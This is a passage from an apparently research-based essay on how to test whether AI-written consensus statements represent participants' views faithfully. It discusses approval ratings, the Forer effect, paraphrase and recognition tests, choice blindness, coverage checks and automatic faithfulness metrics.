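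GPT-4o wrote two slates for reviews of an obesity drug, one based on the reviews and one based only on the topic and the word limit. The slate written without the reviews scored higher, at 3.15 against 2.75. If those scores are close to the ratings the reviewers would have given, a text can seem to represent people without drawing on anything they wrote.

### Asking the same people about inclusion and approval

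Stray and colleagues come closest to comparing representation and approval directly, because they asked the same people about both for the same text. They randomly assigned each of 7,434 Americans four of 20 disputed issues, which included gun control, school vouchers and the death penalty. For each issue, participants stated their own position, read an AI's response of about 150 words to a question adapted from Reddit, and rated how far they agreed with seven statements about the response, giving 208,152 ratings in total.

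The eight kinds of response were the ordinary answers of five different models, two responses that argued for one side, and a balanced response that gave each side a paragraph of equal length. The texts were answers to a stranger's question, not consensus statements, and the models had not seen the participants' opinions. As with the validation sample in the abortion pilot, participants judged how well a text fitted their views, not whether it reported those views accurately.

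Besides inclusion and approval, participants rated whether the response was fair, whether it summarised the issue well and whether it was biased against their view. They also rated two statements about trusting the AI and using it in future. Answers to all seven statements were positively correlated, after reversing the scale for bias. Stray and colleagues describe the correlations as moderate to strong, with the bias statement the most weakly related to the rest.

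Of the seven statements, participants agreed most that a response summarised the issue well or was fair, and least that they trusted the AI or would use it again. "I approve of this AI response" fell in the middle, and the researchers used it for their main results partly for that reason. They conclude that all seven statements measure a single underlying construct, and point to earlier studies of news credibility in which readers' judgements of accuracy, fairness and completeness were also correlated.

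The correlations don't establish that approval ratings make a separate question about inclusion redundant, and the paper's own results give a reason to doubt it. On average, people approved less of a balanced response than of one arguing for their own side. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and from 0.75 to 0.69 among those on the more liberal side, while ratings of fairness fell by 2% at most. Two ratings can be strongly correlated across all the texts and still respond differently to a particular change in a text.

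The gap is clearest on abortion, where approval on the conservative side was 26% lower for balanced responses than for those arguing the conservative case. The balanced responses gave that case its own paragraph, so Stray and colleagues attribute the lower approval to people objecting that the other side was included at all. One participant complained about a balanced response on school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

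### What a strong correlation can mean

A strong correlation between "includes my view" and "I approve" has at least three possible explanations, each with different consequences for measuring faithfulness.

People may not distinguish between a text that includes them and a text they like, and may answer both questions from a single judgement, something like "this is on my side". Asking about inclusion would then measure approval a second time.

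There may be a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences more specific judgements. A reader who likes a response may tick "agree" for inclusion without checking, even though she could tell the difference if she looked. The design made this easy because the statements appeared together in one grid, on one scale, straight after the response. The weaker result for bias fits this explanation. Stray and colleagues plausibly attribute it to the extra effort of answering a reversed question. But if some people ticked the same column all the way down, that would also have strengthened the correlations among the other statements and weakened those with the reversed one.

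Alternatively, inclusion and approval may be separate properties that happened to coincide in these texts. A response arguing for a participant's side includes their view and is pleasant for them to read, while a response arguing for the other side leaves their view out and isn't pleasant to read. Ratings of inclusion and approval will be positively correlated in any collection with many texts like these, whether or not participants can tell the two apart.

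In the invented dispute, the correlation between approval and faithfulness depends heavily on which texts are included. P1's approval scores for statements A, B and C were 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, and the faithfulness scores for P1 were 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, which gives a correlation of −0.92. If we add a speech in favour of the closure, which scores 0.9 on both measures for P1, and a speech against it, which scores 0.1 on both, the correlation across the five texts is +0.56, even though P1's opinion of the original three hasn't changed.

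To separate the explanations, we need texts that please people without conveying their view, and texts that convey it accurately without pleasing them. Statement A is the first kind, and statement B is the second kind for the two opponents of the closure. The balanced responses are somewhat like B, but the researchers didn't create a response like A. Their data set is public, so someone could calculate the correlations separately for balanced responses on a single issue. Much weaker correlations there would favour the explanation that the properties coincided in the full set of texts. If the correlations stayed strong, we would still need to separate a halo effect from a single judgement, perhaps by asking about inclusion and approval on different days.

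### The Forer effect

Psychologist Bertram Forer's 1949 paper *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* gives an older reason to be careful about asking people whether a text describes them. Forer gave 39 of his students a personality test and later handed each one a sketch supposedly based on the results. All the sketches were identical, and he had taken most of the sentences from an astrology book. One sentence described the reader as sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated the sketch about 4.3 on average for how well it revealed their basic characteristics.

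People tend to accept vague, general descriptions of themselves as accurate, which psychologists call the Forer effect or the Barnum effect. Dickson and Kelly's review of the research, *The "Barnum Effect" in Personality Assessment* (1985), found that people rate such descriptions as more accurate when they believe the description was written specifically for them, and accept flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones.

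Both conditions are common in AI mediation. Participants know that the mediator wrote the statement from their group's opinions, and training a mediator on approval rewards it for making the group sound reasonable. Statement A, which says that everyone wants a clean, safe and open city centre, is close to a Forer sketch for a political dispute. Participants might well say that it captured their view.

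Forer's students had nothing to reject, whereas people in the abortion pilot's validation sample rejected many of the statements they read. They probably knew their opinions on abortion better than the students knew their own personalities. The survey also asked participants to explain which parts of each statement they disagreed with and what was missing, which should discourage careless acceptance. So the high ratings are decent evidence that people found a statement on their side of the issue.

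The ratings are much weaker evidence that the statement covered what those people thought. Slightly more than half the sample, 54 people, gave their assigned statement the top rating, "exceptionally", in a survey that defined an ideal summary as one capturing all their thoughts and feelings. The statements were three sentences long, while the original participants' answers to Fish and colleagues ran from 57 to 868 words, not counting their comments on the example statements. Three sentences written from other people's answers are unlikely to have contained everything that each of the 54 thought about abortion. They probably chose "exceptionally" because the statement got their main point right and included nothing they objected to.

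A high rating from a participant is better evidence that the statement doesn't distort their view than that it covers their view. Participants can see a reversed point in the text and object to it, but they notice an omitted point only if they remember it. A high rating doesn't rule out distortion either, since experiments on choice blindness have found that people sometimes defend an answer they never gave.

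A general consensus statement may still be a good one despite the Forer effect. Forer's sketch was useless as a personality test because it fitted everybody, but a consensus statement is meant to fit everybody in the group. If five people share a view, all five should rate a text expressing it highly, and those ratings would be correct. We also can't infer from Forer's experiment how strong the effect is for political opinions. Neither Fish and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues compared vague and specific versions of the same position.

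Such a comparison would be fairly cheap to run. Participants could write their opinions and then rate two unlabelled statements, one based on their own group's opinions and one based on those of another group that was split in the same way. Bakker and colleagues did something similar when they withheld some people's opinions from the model, but they asked only about agreement and quality. If participants said both statements captured their view equally well, the rating would be measuring how well a text suits people on their side of the issue. If they reliably rated their own group's statement higher, the rating would reflect at least some of what they had written.

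## What does a paraphrase test add?

When participants rate a statement, they give one verdict on the whole text, and it is often unclear what they are judging. In a paraphrase test, one party restates a position, and the person who holds it, or a judge, decides only whether the restatement is accurate. A participant can do this without saying whether they like the text.

The idea comes from psychotherapy. Carl Rogers, an American psychologist, gave a talk on breakdowns in communication at Northwestern University in 1951 (The Marginalian, *How to Fix Breakdowns in Communication*, 2025). He developed the argument in a 1952 article, later reprinted in *Barriers and Gateways to Communication* (Rogers and Roethlisberger, 1991). Rogers thought the main obstacle to communication was people's tendency to approve or disapprove of a remark before they had understood it. He suggested stopping an argument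 and requiring each person, before speaking, to restate the previous speaker's ideas and feelings "accurately and to that speaker's satisfaction". In a labour dispute, the union would have to put management's case in terms that management accepted, but would not have to agree with it.

Rogers also imagined a version for mediators, in which a neutral group would visit two countries in a dispute and summarise each one's views, revising the summary until that country agreed that it was right. The group would then publish both summaries. An AI mediator has a similar job, except that Rogers's group would not write a joint statement. Rogers expected people to exaggerate less once they saw that somebody understood them, but he based this on experience with small groups and said he did not know whether it would work with large ones. In a commentary printed with the 1991 version, John Gabarro of Harvard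 Business School objects that understanding cannot resolve a conflict by itself. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't affect the use of paraphrasing as a measurement.

Anatol Rapoport, who studied conflict and game theory, adopted the rule for political debate. Part III of his *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) concerns the ethics of debate and includes a chapter called "The Assurance of Understanding". In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Rogerian argument*, he credits Rogers with the proposal that opponents state each other's case before their own. He asks them to look for merit in that case only after they have stated it. *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), a reply to one of his articles, accepts his principles for conflicts between individuals but calls them difficult to apply even there. It cites as evidence Rapoport's own comments on a paper by the reply's author.

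Many people know the rule from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to a note reproduced in *Rapoport's Rules*, he wrote his version from his memory of lost letters. Dennett wants the other person to say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". That is good manners in a debate, but it requires more than faithfulness. A participant might well thank a mediator for giving her a better argument than the one she wrote, even though the mediator would be overstating her case.

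### Judges who share the view

In a post for Econlib (2011), the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a contest in restating opposing views, which he called an "ideological Turing test" after the test in which a computer tries to pass for human in conversation. He was responding to the economist Paul Krugman's claim that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan, a libertarian, would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would face the same test among libertarians.

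Rogers lets the person whose view is being paraphrased judge the paraphrase. Caplan has strangers who share that view judge only whether the speaker sounds like one of them. They also must not know who is speaking. When a libertarian blogger tried to simulate liberal arguments, more readers thought the attempt had failed than thought it had succeeded. The blogger's own account, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), attributes this partly to readers knowing in advance that a libertarian had written the arguments.

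Researchers have since run written versions with large samples. Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes one with data from 2019. The researchers asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words explaining why they belonged to a party. They assigned the party at random, so about half the writers were pretending. They then paid 746 other partisans to judge which statements were genuine. The judges did no better than chance, even on statements presented as coming from their own party. A statistical model classified about 70% correctly, so the fakes differed from the genuine statements in ways that the judges missed.

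The pretenders' success is an encouraging sign of how well the parties understand each other, but it makes the test a poor check on a consensus statement. The pretenders knew nothing about any individual on the other side and passed by writing what members of that party typically write. In the invented dispute over closing a city centre to cars, a mediator could write that P5 opposes the closure because shops would lose trade. Other opponents would find that believable, but only P5, or somebody who had read P5's opinion, would know that the real reason was a disability.

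Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, scored imitations by how much the imitated side agreed with them. They asked 600 people for three reasons someone might hold their own position on veganism, Covid-19 vaccines or Brexit, and three reasons an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people, who didn't know which side the writers were on, rated their agreement with the reasons on a seven-point scale. An imitation passed if people on the imitated side rated it at least as high as their average rating for reasons from their own side, rounded to the nearest point. About 54% of imitations passed on vaccines, 64% to 66% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. The researchers had first removed insults from the reasons, which presumably raised the pass rates.

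Because the raters reported agreement, this scoring mixes approval with accuracy. Brand and colleagues also tried an absolute standard, under which an imitation passed only if raters chose "agree" or "strongly agree". Non-vegans imitating vegans passed 71% of the time, but vegans imitating non-vegans passed only 32%. Non-vegans gave the vegans' imitations an average of 4.46 and reasons written by other non-vegans 4.49, so the low pass rate reflects their lukewarm view of the arguments for their own side rather than a failure by vegans to understand them. A mediator judged by agreement would have the same trouble with any participant who holds a position half-heartedly.

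People don't always imitate their opponents well. In *The straw man effect* (2022), partisans described the most common arguments for and against ObamaCare, the US health insurance reform. Experimental History reports that they described them poorly.

### Three tests for a consensus statement

None of these experiments used consensus statements, so we can only reason about how well a paraphrase test would work on a mediator's output. Such a test has to compare a statement written for several people with one participant's view. The participant can accept or correct a restatement, or pick the right one from several, or an outsider can try to infer the participant's position from the statement alone.

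An **acceptance test** follows Rogers's neutral group. A tester reads the statement, writes down what it conveys about a participant's position, and asks the participant whether this restatement is right. Statement C begins "We support closing the centre to private cars" and exempts disabled drivers, so the restatement for P5 would be "You support the closure, provided disabled drivers are exempt." P5 then accepts or corrects it. The tester counts how many restatements participants accept unchanged and records the corrections.

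The restatement of each participant's view has to be drawn from the consensus statement. A mediator could instead restate each person's opinion before drafting, and that might be useful, but if P5 accepted that restatement, it would show only that the mediator understood P5. The mediator could still write statement A, about a clean and safe centre, which includes nobody's view of the closure.

An acceptance test should be fairly good at catching distortion, because the participant has a definite claim to check and is invited to object. The corrections also show the tester what went wrong, which a low rating doesn't. The test is worse at catching omissions. For example, the restatement for P5 from statement A would be "You want a city centre that is clean, safe and open to everyone", and P5 would probably accept it because it is true. The Forer effect is as much a problem here as with ratings.

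Participants may also use corrections to improve their position instead of reporting it. The critique stage of the Habermas Machine has this problem, because participants can ask for any change, including one unrelated to what they first wrote.

A **recognition test** makes it harder to say yes to everything:

1. The tester writes a restatement of the participant's position, going only by the statement.
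2. The tester reads the participant's stated opinion and writes several near alternatives. Each changes or adds one thing, such as the verdict, the reason or a condition.
3. The participant sees all the versions in random order, in the same style and at similar length, and picks the one closest to what they originally wrote. They can also answer "none of these".

The statement passes for that participant if they pick the version based on it. With *k* versions, ignoring "none of these", someone guessing would pick it 1/*k* of the time. If a share *p* of participants pick it, the usual correction for guessing is

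score = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

If participants choose among four versions and 70% pick the statement's version, the score is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 0.6. The score is 0 if everyone guesses and 1 if everyone picks the statement's version.

This test can catch vagueness. If one alternative reads "You want a clean, safe centre, and you oppose closing it to cars", P5 will probably prefer it to the bare version from statement A. The participant's choice also gives the tester a clue to what is wrong with the statement. However, the result depends heavily on the alternatives. Nearly every statement will pass if they are far from the participant's view, and if they are very close, participants will be choosing between wordings. The test also can't detect a missing point if none of the versions mentions it.

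In a **reconstruction test**, the participant has nothing to do after writing an opinion:

1. A person or a language model reads the question and the statement, but none of the opinions.
2. This reader writes down the position of each member of the group, as far as the statement allows.
3. The tester pairs these reconstructions with the stated opinions in whatever way gives the best overall match, and scores how much of each opinion the reader recovered.
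4. Another reader does the same from the question alone. The tester subtracts this second score from the first.

The subtraction is needed because a well-informed reader can guess a lot without the statement. The writers who pretended to belong to the other party wrote convincing statements from general knowledge. A reader might correctly guess that someone opposes closing a city centre because it would hurt trade, even if the statement never mentions shops.

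A reconstruction test measures what a reader would learn from the published statement alone, and it doesn't depend on participants' memory or self-knowledge. It can reveal omissions and distortions. But the reader may miss something the statement does convey, and the tester still needs a reliable way to compare a reconstruction with a participant's opinion.

The table shows what we should expect from each test for P5. Statement B is the report that gives both sides with their reasons.

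| Test | Statement A | Statement B | Statement C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | P5 probably accepts a true but nearly empty restatement | P5 accepts | P5 should object to "You support the closure", but might not |
| Recognition | P5 prefers a version that mentions opposing the closure | P5 picks the statement's version | P5 prefers a version that opposes the closure |
| Reconstruction | The reader learns nothing about P5's view of the closure | The reader recovers P5's view, but not whose it is | The reader concludes that P5 supports the closure |

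A statement can score low on a reconstruction test without being flawed. Suppose all five people, including P4 and P5, discuss statement C and then adopt it as a settlement. C is now a fair joint position, but nobody could tell from it that two of the five had initially opposed the closure. A joint position doesn't need to show who held which view, and people who made concessions may prefer that it doesn't. The test therefore suits reports better than joint positions. For a joint position, it would make more sense to ask the reader what the group has agreed to, and then ask the members whether the reader's answer is right.

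Even for a report, a high score can mean less privacy for participants. A reader can recover P5's position from statement B because B mentions a disability. In a group of five, anyone who knows the members could probably identify P5.

### People accept restatements that reverse their views

An acceptance test relies on participants to notice when a restatement is wrong. Experiments on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that somebody has switched the outcome of their choice, give reason to doubt that they will. In the first experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained the choice. In three of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other face. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*.

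Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral and political opinions. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to combat crime and terrorism. The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants folded that page over the back, the slip stuck there and exposed versions of two statements with the opposite meaning. Their original ratings were now next to the reversed statements, in which "forbidden", for instance, had become "permitted".

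The experimenters then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. To avoid misunderstanding, they restated each answer as a question, "so you do agree that…?" This is almost an acceptance test, but one in which the experimenters knew the restatement was wrong.

Participants noticed 44% of the reversals on general principles and 50% of those on current issues, counting the ones they mentioned only afterwards. 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. Three raters who read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers agreed that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once.

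Some of the missed reversals were of opinions that participants held strongly. The missed reversals had moved participants' answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Participants with stronger views on an item were more likely to notice its reversal, but they still missed 31% of reversals when they had chosen an end of the scale. Those who said their moral opinions were strong in general were no more likely to notice a reversal than the rest.

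We can't assume that participants in AI mediation would miss half of a mediator's errors. Hall and colleagues' participants had only circled a number, and the altered sheet in front of them appeared to be their own record of what they thought. Someone who has just written 65 words about a policy has more to remember, and has less reason to believe a machine's account over their own memory. On the other hand, a complete reversal ought to be the easiest error to notice. A mediator is more likely to drop a condition or make a cautious view sound firm, and participants could well miss those errors more often. (The section on language-model judges takes up how rarely users of Habermolt corrected their AI agents.)

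### Choice blindness in feedback on AI

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found a higher rate of missed swaps among people giving the kind of feedback that developers use to train language models. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses and chose the better one. In four of each participant's trials, the next page showed the rejected response labelled as the chosen one and asked the participant to justify the choice. Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps. However, they were judging unfamiliar text rather than their own views, and 40% of them showed some awareness of the swaps, whether or not they had objected at the time.

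Wu also told 15 language models, in a calm tone, that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The models could usually reread the reasons they had given for their choice. When Wu had them choose without giving reasons, four of the 15 became significantly more likely to accept the false account, and one of those, DeepSeek-R1, went from 1.5% to 51.7%.

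People are not language models, but this suggests an easy precaution: show participants their stated opinion next to the restatement, as Bakker and colleagues did with their drafts. Hall and colleagues' participants and Wu's had no true record to check against. A recognition test may also help, because it puts an accurate version and a distorted one side by side. Neither remedy has been shown to work for consensus statements.

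Testers could also measure the problem by slipping in some restatements that they know to be wrong. Let *h* be the share of accurate restatements that participants accept, *f* the share of inaccurate ones that they accept, and *q* the share of the mediator's restatements that are accurate. The overall acceptance rate is then

A = qh + (1 − q)f, so q = (A − f) / (h − f)

Suppose participants accept 90% of a mediator's restatements, including every accurate one and half of the inaccurate ones. The share that is accurate, *q*, is then (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8, so a fifth of the restatements are wrong, although participants objected to only a tenth. If *f*, the share of inaccurate restatements that participants accept, were as high as the 91% in Wu's experiment, participants would accept about nine restatements in ten even if every one were wrong. The planted errors used to estimate *f*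 would need to resemble the mediator's real ones, since people may catch a reversal more easily than an omission.

Undetected errors would matter more if developers used acceptances to train a mediator. Wu trained reward models after deliberately swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer would be unlikely to notice. The average gap between that model's scores for preferred and rejected responses halved once about 16% of labels were wrong. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33%. Swapping the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart nearly destroyed the signal in both models. People are probably also least likely to notice mistakes in such pairs.

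People who accept a planted false restatement may come to believe it. Wu cites earlier experiments in which undetected reversals of political attitudes shifted people's voting intentions. If P5 agrees that "You support the closure" and then starts to believe it, P5 may later approve of statement C sincerely. A mediator's accidental errors could have the same effect, and an acceptance test would then measure agreement that it had helped to produce. Testers should therefore plant errors only after participants have finished deliberating, and tell them about the errors afterwards, as Hall and colleagues did.

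## How is a statement checked against what participants wrote?

People often miss errors in accounts of their own views, so it helps to have a check that doesn't depend on their noticing. A coverage check compares the statement with each participant's stated opinion, one claim at a time:

1. Split the opinion into separate claims.
2. For each claim, decide whether the statement conveys it, omits it or contradicts it.
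3. Work out the coverage (the share of the claims that the statement conveys) and the contradiction rate (the share that it contradicts).
4. Repeat this for every participant, then take the mean and the worst score in the group.

In the invented dispute over closing a city centre to cars, suppose P4 wrote: "I oppose closing the centre to private cars. The shops would lose trade. If the council does it anyway, it should exempt deliveries and run a six-month trial first." The mediator then writes for the group: "We support closing the centre to private cars after a six-month trial, with more buses and an exemption for deliveries."

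| P4's claim | Matching words in the statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I oppose closing the centre to private cars | "We support closing the centre to private cars" | Contradicted |
| The shops would lose trade | None | Omitted |
| Any closure should exempt deliveries | "an exemption for deliveries" | Conveyed |
| Any closure should start with a six-month trial | "after a six-month trial" | Conveyed |

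P4's coverage is 2/4, or 0.5, and the contradiction rate is 1/4, or 0.25. Coverage alone would not reveal the contradiction, because a text that conveyed the same two claims and left out the other two would also score 0.5 without presenting P4 as a supporter of the closure. Both rates weight every claim equally, so a checker should also record separately whether the statement gets each participant's overall position right.

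The statement also says P4 asked for more buses, which P4 never mentioned. A check that only looks for P4's claims in the statement can't detect this. The checker also has to look for each of the statement's four claims in P4's opinion, which contains only two of them.

Suppose the coverage scores of the other participants are 1 for P1, 0.75 for P2 and P3, and 0.25 for P5. The group mean is 0.65 and the minimum is 0.25. The minimum draws attention to P5, but it is very sensitive to mistakes by the checker. If a statement conveyed all four claims of all five participants, and the checker had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly marking each claim as omitted, mean coverage would still be about 0.9. The minimum would be 0.75 or lower 88% of the time, because a single mistake among the 20 claims lowers it (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). So a low minimum is mainly a reason to reread that participant's opinion.

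Two checkers may also split the same opinion into different claims. If one counted the loss of trade as two claims (that shops would lose customers and that some would close), P4's coverage would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. Ri and colleagues, whose formulas for coverage and faithfulness appeared earlier, had pairs of annotators mark the main points in the same five political documents. On average, 67% of the passages one annotator marked overlapped with a passage the other marked, compared with 24% for passages picked at random. The overlap was 92% for summaries, but they were so short that random picking would have given 65%. Participants' opinions are also short, which should make them easier to split consistently than articles.

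### Similar texts can contradict each other

It would be easier to skip the splitting and have software measure how close the whole statement is to the whole opinion. The usual way is to turn both texts into embeddings and calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(x, y) = e(x) · e(y) / (|e(x)| |e(y)|)

The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An embedding reflects a text's topic, vocabulary and grammar as well as its stance, and reversing the stance changes little of the rest. In a simplified example, an embedding has 100 numbers of equal size, and only three depend on whether the text is for or against something. Reversing the stance flips the sign of those three, so the similarity between the original text and the reversed one is (97 − 3) / 100, or 0.94. Real embeddings behave in much the same way, although they don't keep stance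 in separate numbers.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Across nine embedding models, the sentence's similarity to the paraphrase ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, and its similarity to the negation ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. Eight of the models rated the negation as closer, and the ninth rated the two equal.

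Cao then ran a larger test on pairs of sentences that people had already rated for similarity. For pairs rated fairly similar (0.6 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1), the models put the first sentence closer to its own negation than to the second sentence 52% of the time. For pairs rated very different, this happened 99% of the time.

Similarity scores rank errors in the wrong order for a coverage check. A statement that reverses P4's opposition to the closure would probably score higher than one that never mentions the closure, although the reversal misrepresents P4 more seriously. Cao improved the results significantly by giving more weight to the parts of an embedding that respond to negation. In their analysis of the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues avoided some of the problem by measuring only where a text fell between yes and no, but this ignored most of the text's content.

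A language model can also do the comparison without embeddings. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), a model continues a statement based on only one participant's opinion. The probability that such a model assigns to a text could measure how well the text fits that opinion, as the section on training discusses.

### How well do automatic metrics agree with people?

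Researchers in news summarisation have built metrics meant to detect contradictions. Many use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These outcomes match the three results in a coverage check, so the metrics appear usable for that check without modification.

An early attempt to use existing faithfulness metrics on political opinions went badly. In *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, Deas and McKeown (2024) gave language models about ten passages of commentary from the American left and right and asked for a one-sentence summary of each side. No faithfulness metric existed for this task, so they borrowed two from other kinds of summarising. SummaC uses natural language inference, and AlignScore estimates how far the source supports the summary.

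Six political science students also judged 40 left-leaning and 40 right-leaning summaries, with two students judging each summary. They used four-point scales, from no match to a complete match, to rate how well a summary matched most of the passages in target, stance and strength of feeling. They also rated whether the passages supported the summary's reasoning and whether the summary showed how far the passages agreed with each other. Rating strength is a useful addition to a coverage check. For example, "Some shops might lose a little trade" seems to convey P4's second claim, but it is much weaker than what P4 wrote.

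The borrowed metrics barely agreed with the students' ratings. Deas and McKeown measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Depending on the scale and the political side, tau ranged from −0.01 to 0.08 for SummaC and from −0.01 to 0.20 for AlignScore. Without ties, a tau of 0.20 means the metric and the students order two summaries the same way 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

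Deas and McKeown also built automatic measures of target, stance and strength. These ranked three language models in largely the same order as the students did, but had almost no correlation with the ratings of individual summaries. Such measures might help someone choose between two mediators, but they couldn't show whether a particular statement represents P4.

For one pair of summaries about William Barr, the US attorney general at the time, AlignScore gave the summary of the right's view 94.4 out of 100 and the summary of the left's view 0.8, although the researchers saw no noticeable errors in either. For most models, both metrics scored the right-leaning summaries significantly higher, and Deas and McKeown suspect that the metrics are politically biased. Such a metric could make a mediator that treats everyone alike appear to misrepresent left-wing participants. Five of the six students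 described themselves as liberal to some degree and none as conservative, so their judgments are an imperfect standard too.

The models also drew more on passages near the start of their input. A mediator also receives participants' opinions in some order, so the participant whose opinion comes last may get less coverage. Developers could test for this by shuffling the opinions and comparing each participant's scores across the different orders.

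### Summaries with known errors

Ri and colleagues tested the metrics on summaries whose correct scores they knew in advance. Five annotators marked the main points in 50 documents from the same collection of commentary, and a language model rewrote these as short key points. The researchers then assembled 370 pairs of documents and summaries, mixing correct points with reversed ones and with points from the other political side. They use "faithfulness" here in their narrower sense, which ignores omissions.

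They compared each metric's scores with the correct ones in two ways. Spearman correlation measures how similar two rankings are and equals 1 when they are identical. The win rate is how often a metric picks the better of two summaries of the same document, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Metric | Coverage: correlation | Coverage: win rate | Faithfulness: correlation | Faithfulness: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
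| ROUGE-L (overlap of words) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word embeddings) | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| SummaC | 0.03 | 0.49 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| AlignScore | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Language model with a scoring prompt | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The language model in the last row, Mistral-7B, is small by current standards. It had the highest correlations, but it picked the more faithful of two summaries hardly more often than chance. Ties are one possible reason, because the coverage prompt used a scale from 1 to 5, and a model that gives both summaries a 4 hasn't picked either.

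AlignScore did far better here than in 2024, probably because the test was easier. Ri and colleagues had inserted complete reversals and points from the opposing side, while the students judged finer differences between summaries that models had written normally. A mediator's mistakes are more likely to resemble those finer differences, so the correlations of 0.65 to 0.71 may overstate how well AlignScore would do on consensus statements.

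Ri and colleagues then used language-model scores to improve a summariser. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write nine summaries of each input, and a different model picked the one with the best scores for coverage and faithfulness. This worked better than having Llama criticise and revise its own summaries, or having several copies of it debate. They also trained Llama on pairs of its own summaries, marking the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred.

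Human annotators checked the results by listing the key points in each document and its summary and matching them. Before training, the model's summaries included an average of 1.34 of a document's key points, omitted 3.06 and added 0.77 that the document didn't contain. After training, the averages were 1.72, 2.50 and 0.62. The annotators never saw the automatic scores but also found the summaries more complete and more accurate, which is good evidence that the scores measure those qualities. The trained model still left out more than half of the key points.

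A consensus statement is a harder case than these summaries. Each summary covered one political side, so including one point rarely meant contradicting another. But in the dispute over cars, a joint position that conveys P1's support for the closure contradicts P4's opposition.

### Simulated lawmakers

A list of errors is more useful to a mediator than a score. In the dissertation *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) collected such lists from language models standing in for Swiss members of parliament. For each of 138 lawmakers from six parties, Gudiño-Rosero built a database of votes, speeches and other documents from 2003 to 2023, which a language-model agent could consult. The agents then wrote positions on 12 proposals that went to popular votes between 2024 and 2026, each starting from the lawmaker's own recorded vote. Another language model, acting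 as mediator, drafted "bridging statements" of up to 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) on behalf of each party.

Each agent responded to a draft in four parts:

- "aligned": what the draft correctly reflects of the agent's position
- "missing": what it leaves out but needs in order to represent that position
- "distorted": what it overstates, understates or misrepresents
- "verdict": one short sentence on how far the agent agrees with the draft overall

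The first three parts are very close to a coverage check. The mediator used them to revise its drafts over five rounds, but they had no effect on the ratings, which Gudiño-Rosero calculated from the verdict alone. The calculation compares the embedding of the verdict with the embeddings of five reference sentences, which run from very unlikely to agree (1) to very likely to agree (5). If *s*ₖ is the similarity to sentence *k*, and *s*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest of the five similarities, the rating is

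r = Σ k(sₖ − sₘᵢₙ) / Σ (sₖ − sₘᵢₙ)

Similarities of 0.70, 0.72, 0.78, 0.84 and 0.80, for instance, give a rating of 3.94. Gudiño-Rosero interprets the rating as how strongly an agent recognises its own position in the draft. But the reference sentences are all about agreement, so it is really a measure of simulated approval. An agent could list a serious distortion and still get a high rating because it agreed with the draft's conclusion. Embeddings' weakness with negation may cause trouble here too, since one reference sentence is "I probably wouldn't agree with this" and another is "I would probably agree with this". (Cao did not test the embedding model that the dissertation uses.)

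Gudiño-Rosero next grouped each party's lawmakers into factions according to how they had voted. A draft covers a faction if the faction's average rating is at least 3.75. With *K* factions,

- coverage of a text = number of factions covered / K
- coverage gap = average coverage of the mediator's four drafts in a round − coverage of the party's press release on the same proposal

If the drafts cover half of the factions on average and the press release covers a quarter, the gap is +0.25. "Coverage" here counts the factions that approve of a text, whereas a coverage check counts the claims that the text conveys. This measure has the advantage of giving small factions the same weight as large ones, but a faction's average can be high even if the text misrepresents one of its members.

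The table shows how often the gap was reliably positive (its whole 95% confidence interval was above zero) after five rounds. As a check, Gudiño-Rosero had a language model rate the press releases again, using the lawmakers' speeches on the proposals. The third column gives the results with these new ratings, and the last column gives their correlation with the agents' ratings.

| Party | Proposals with a positive gap | Using ratings from speeches | Correlation between ratings |
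|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.54 |
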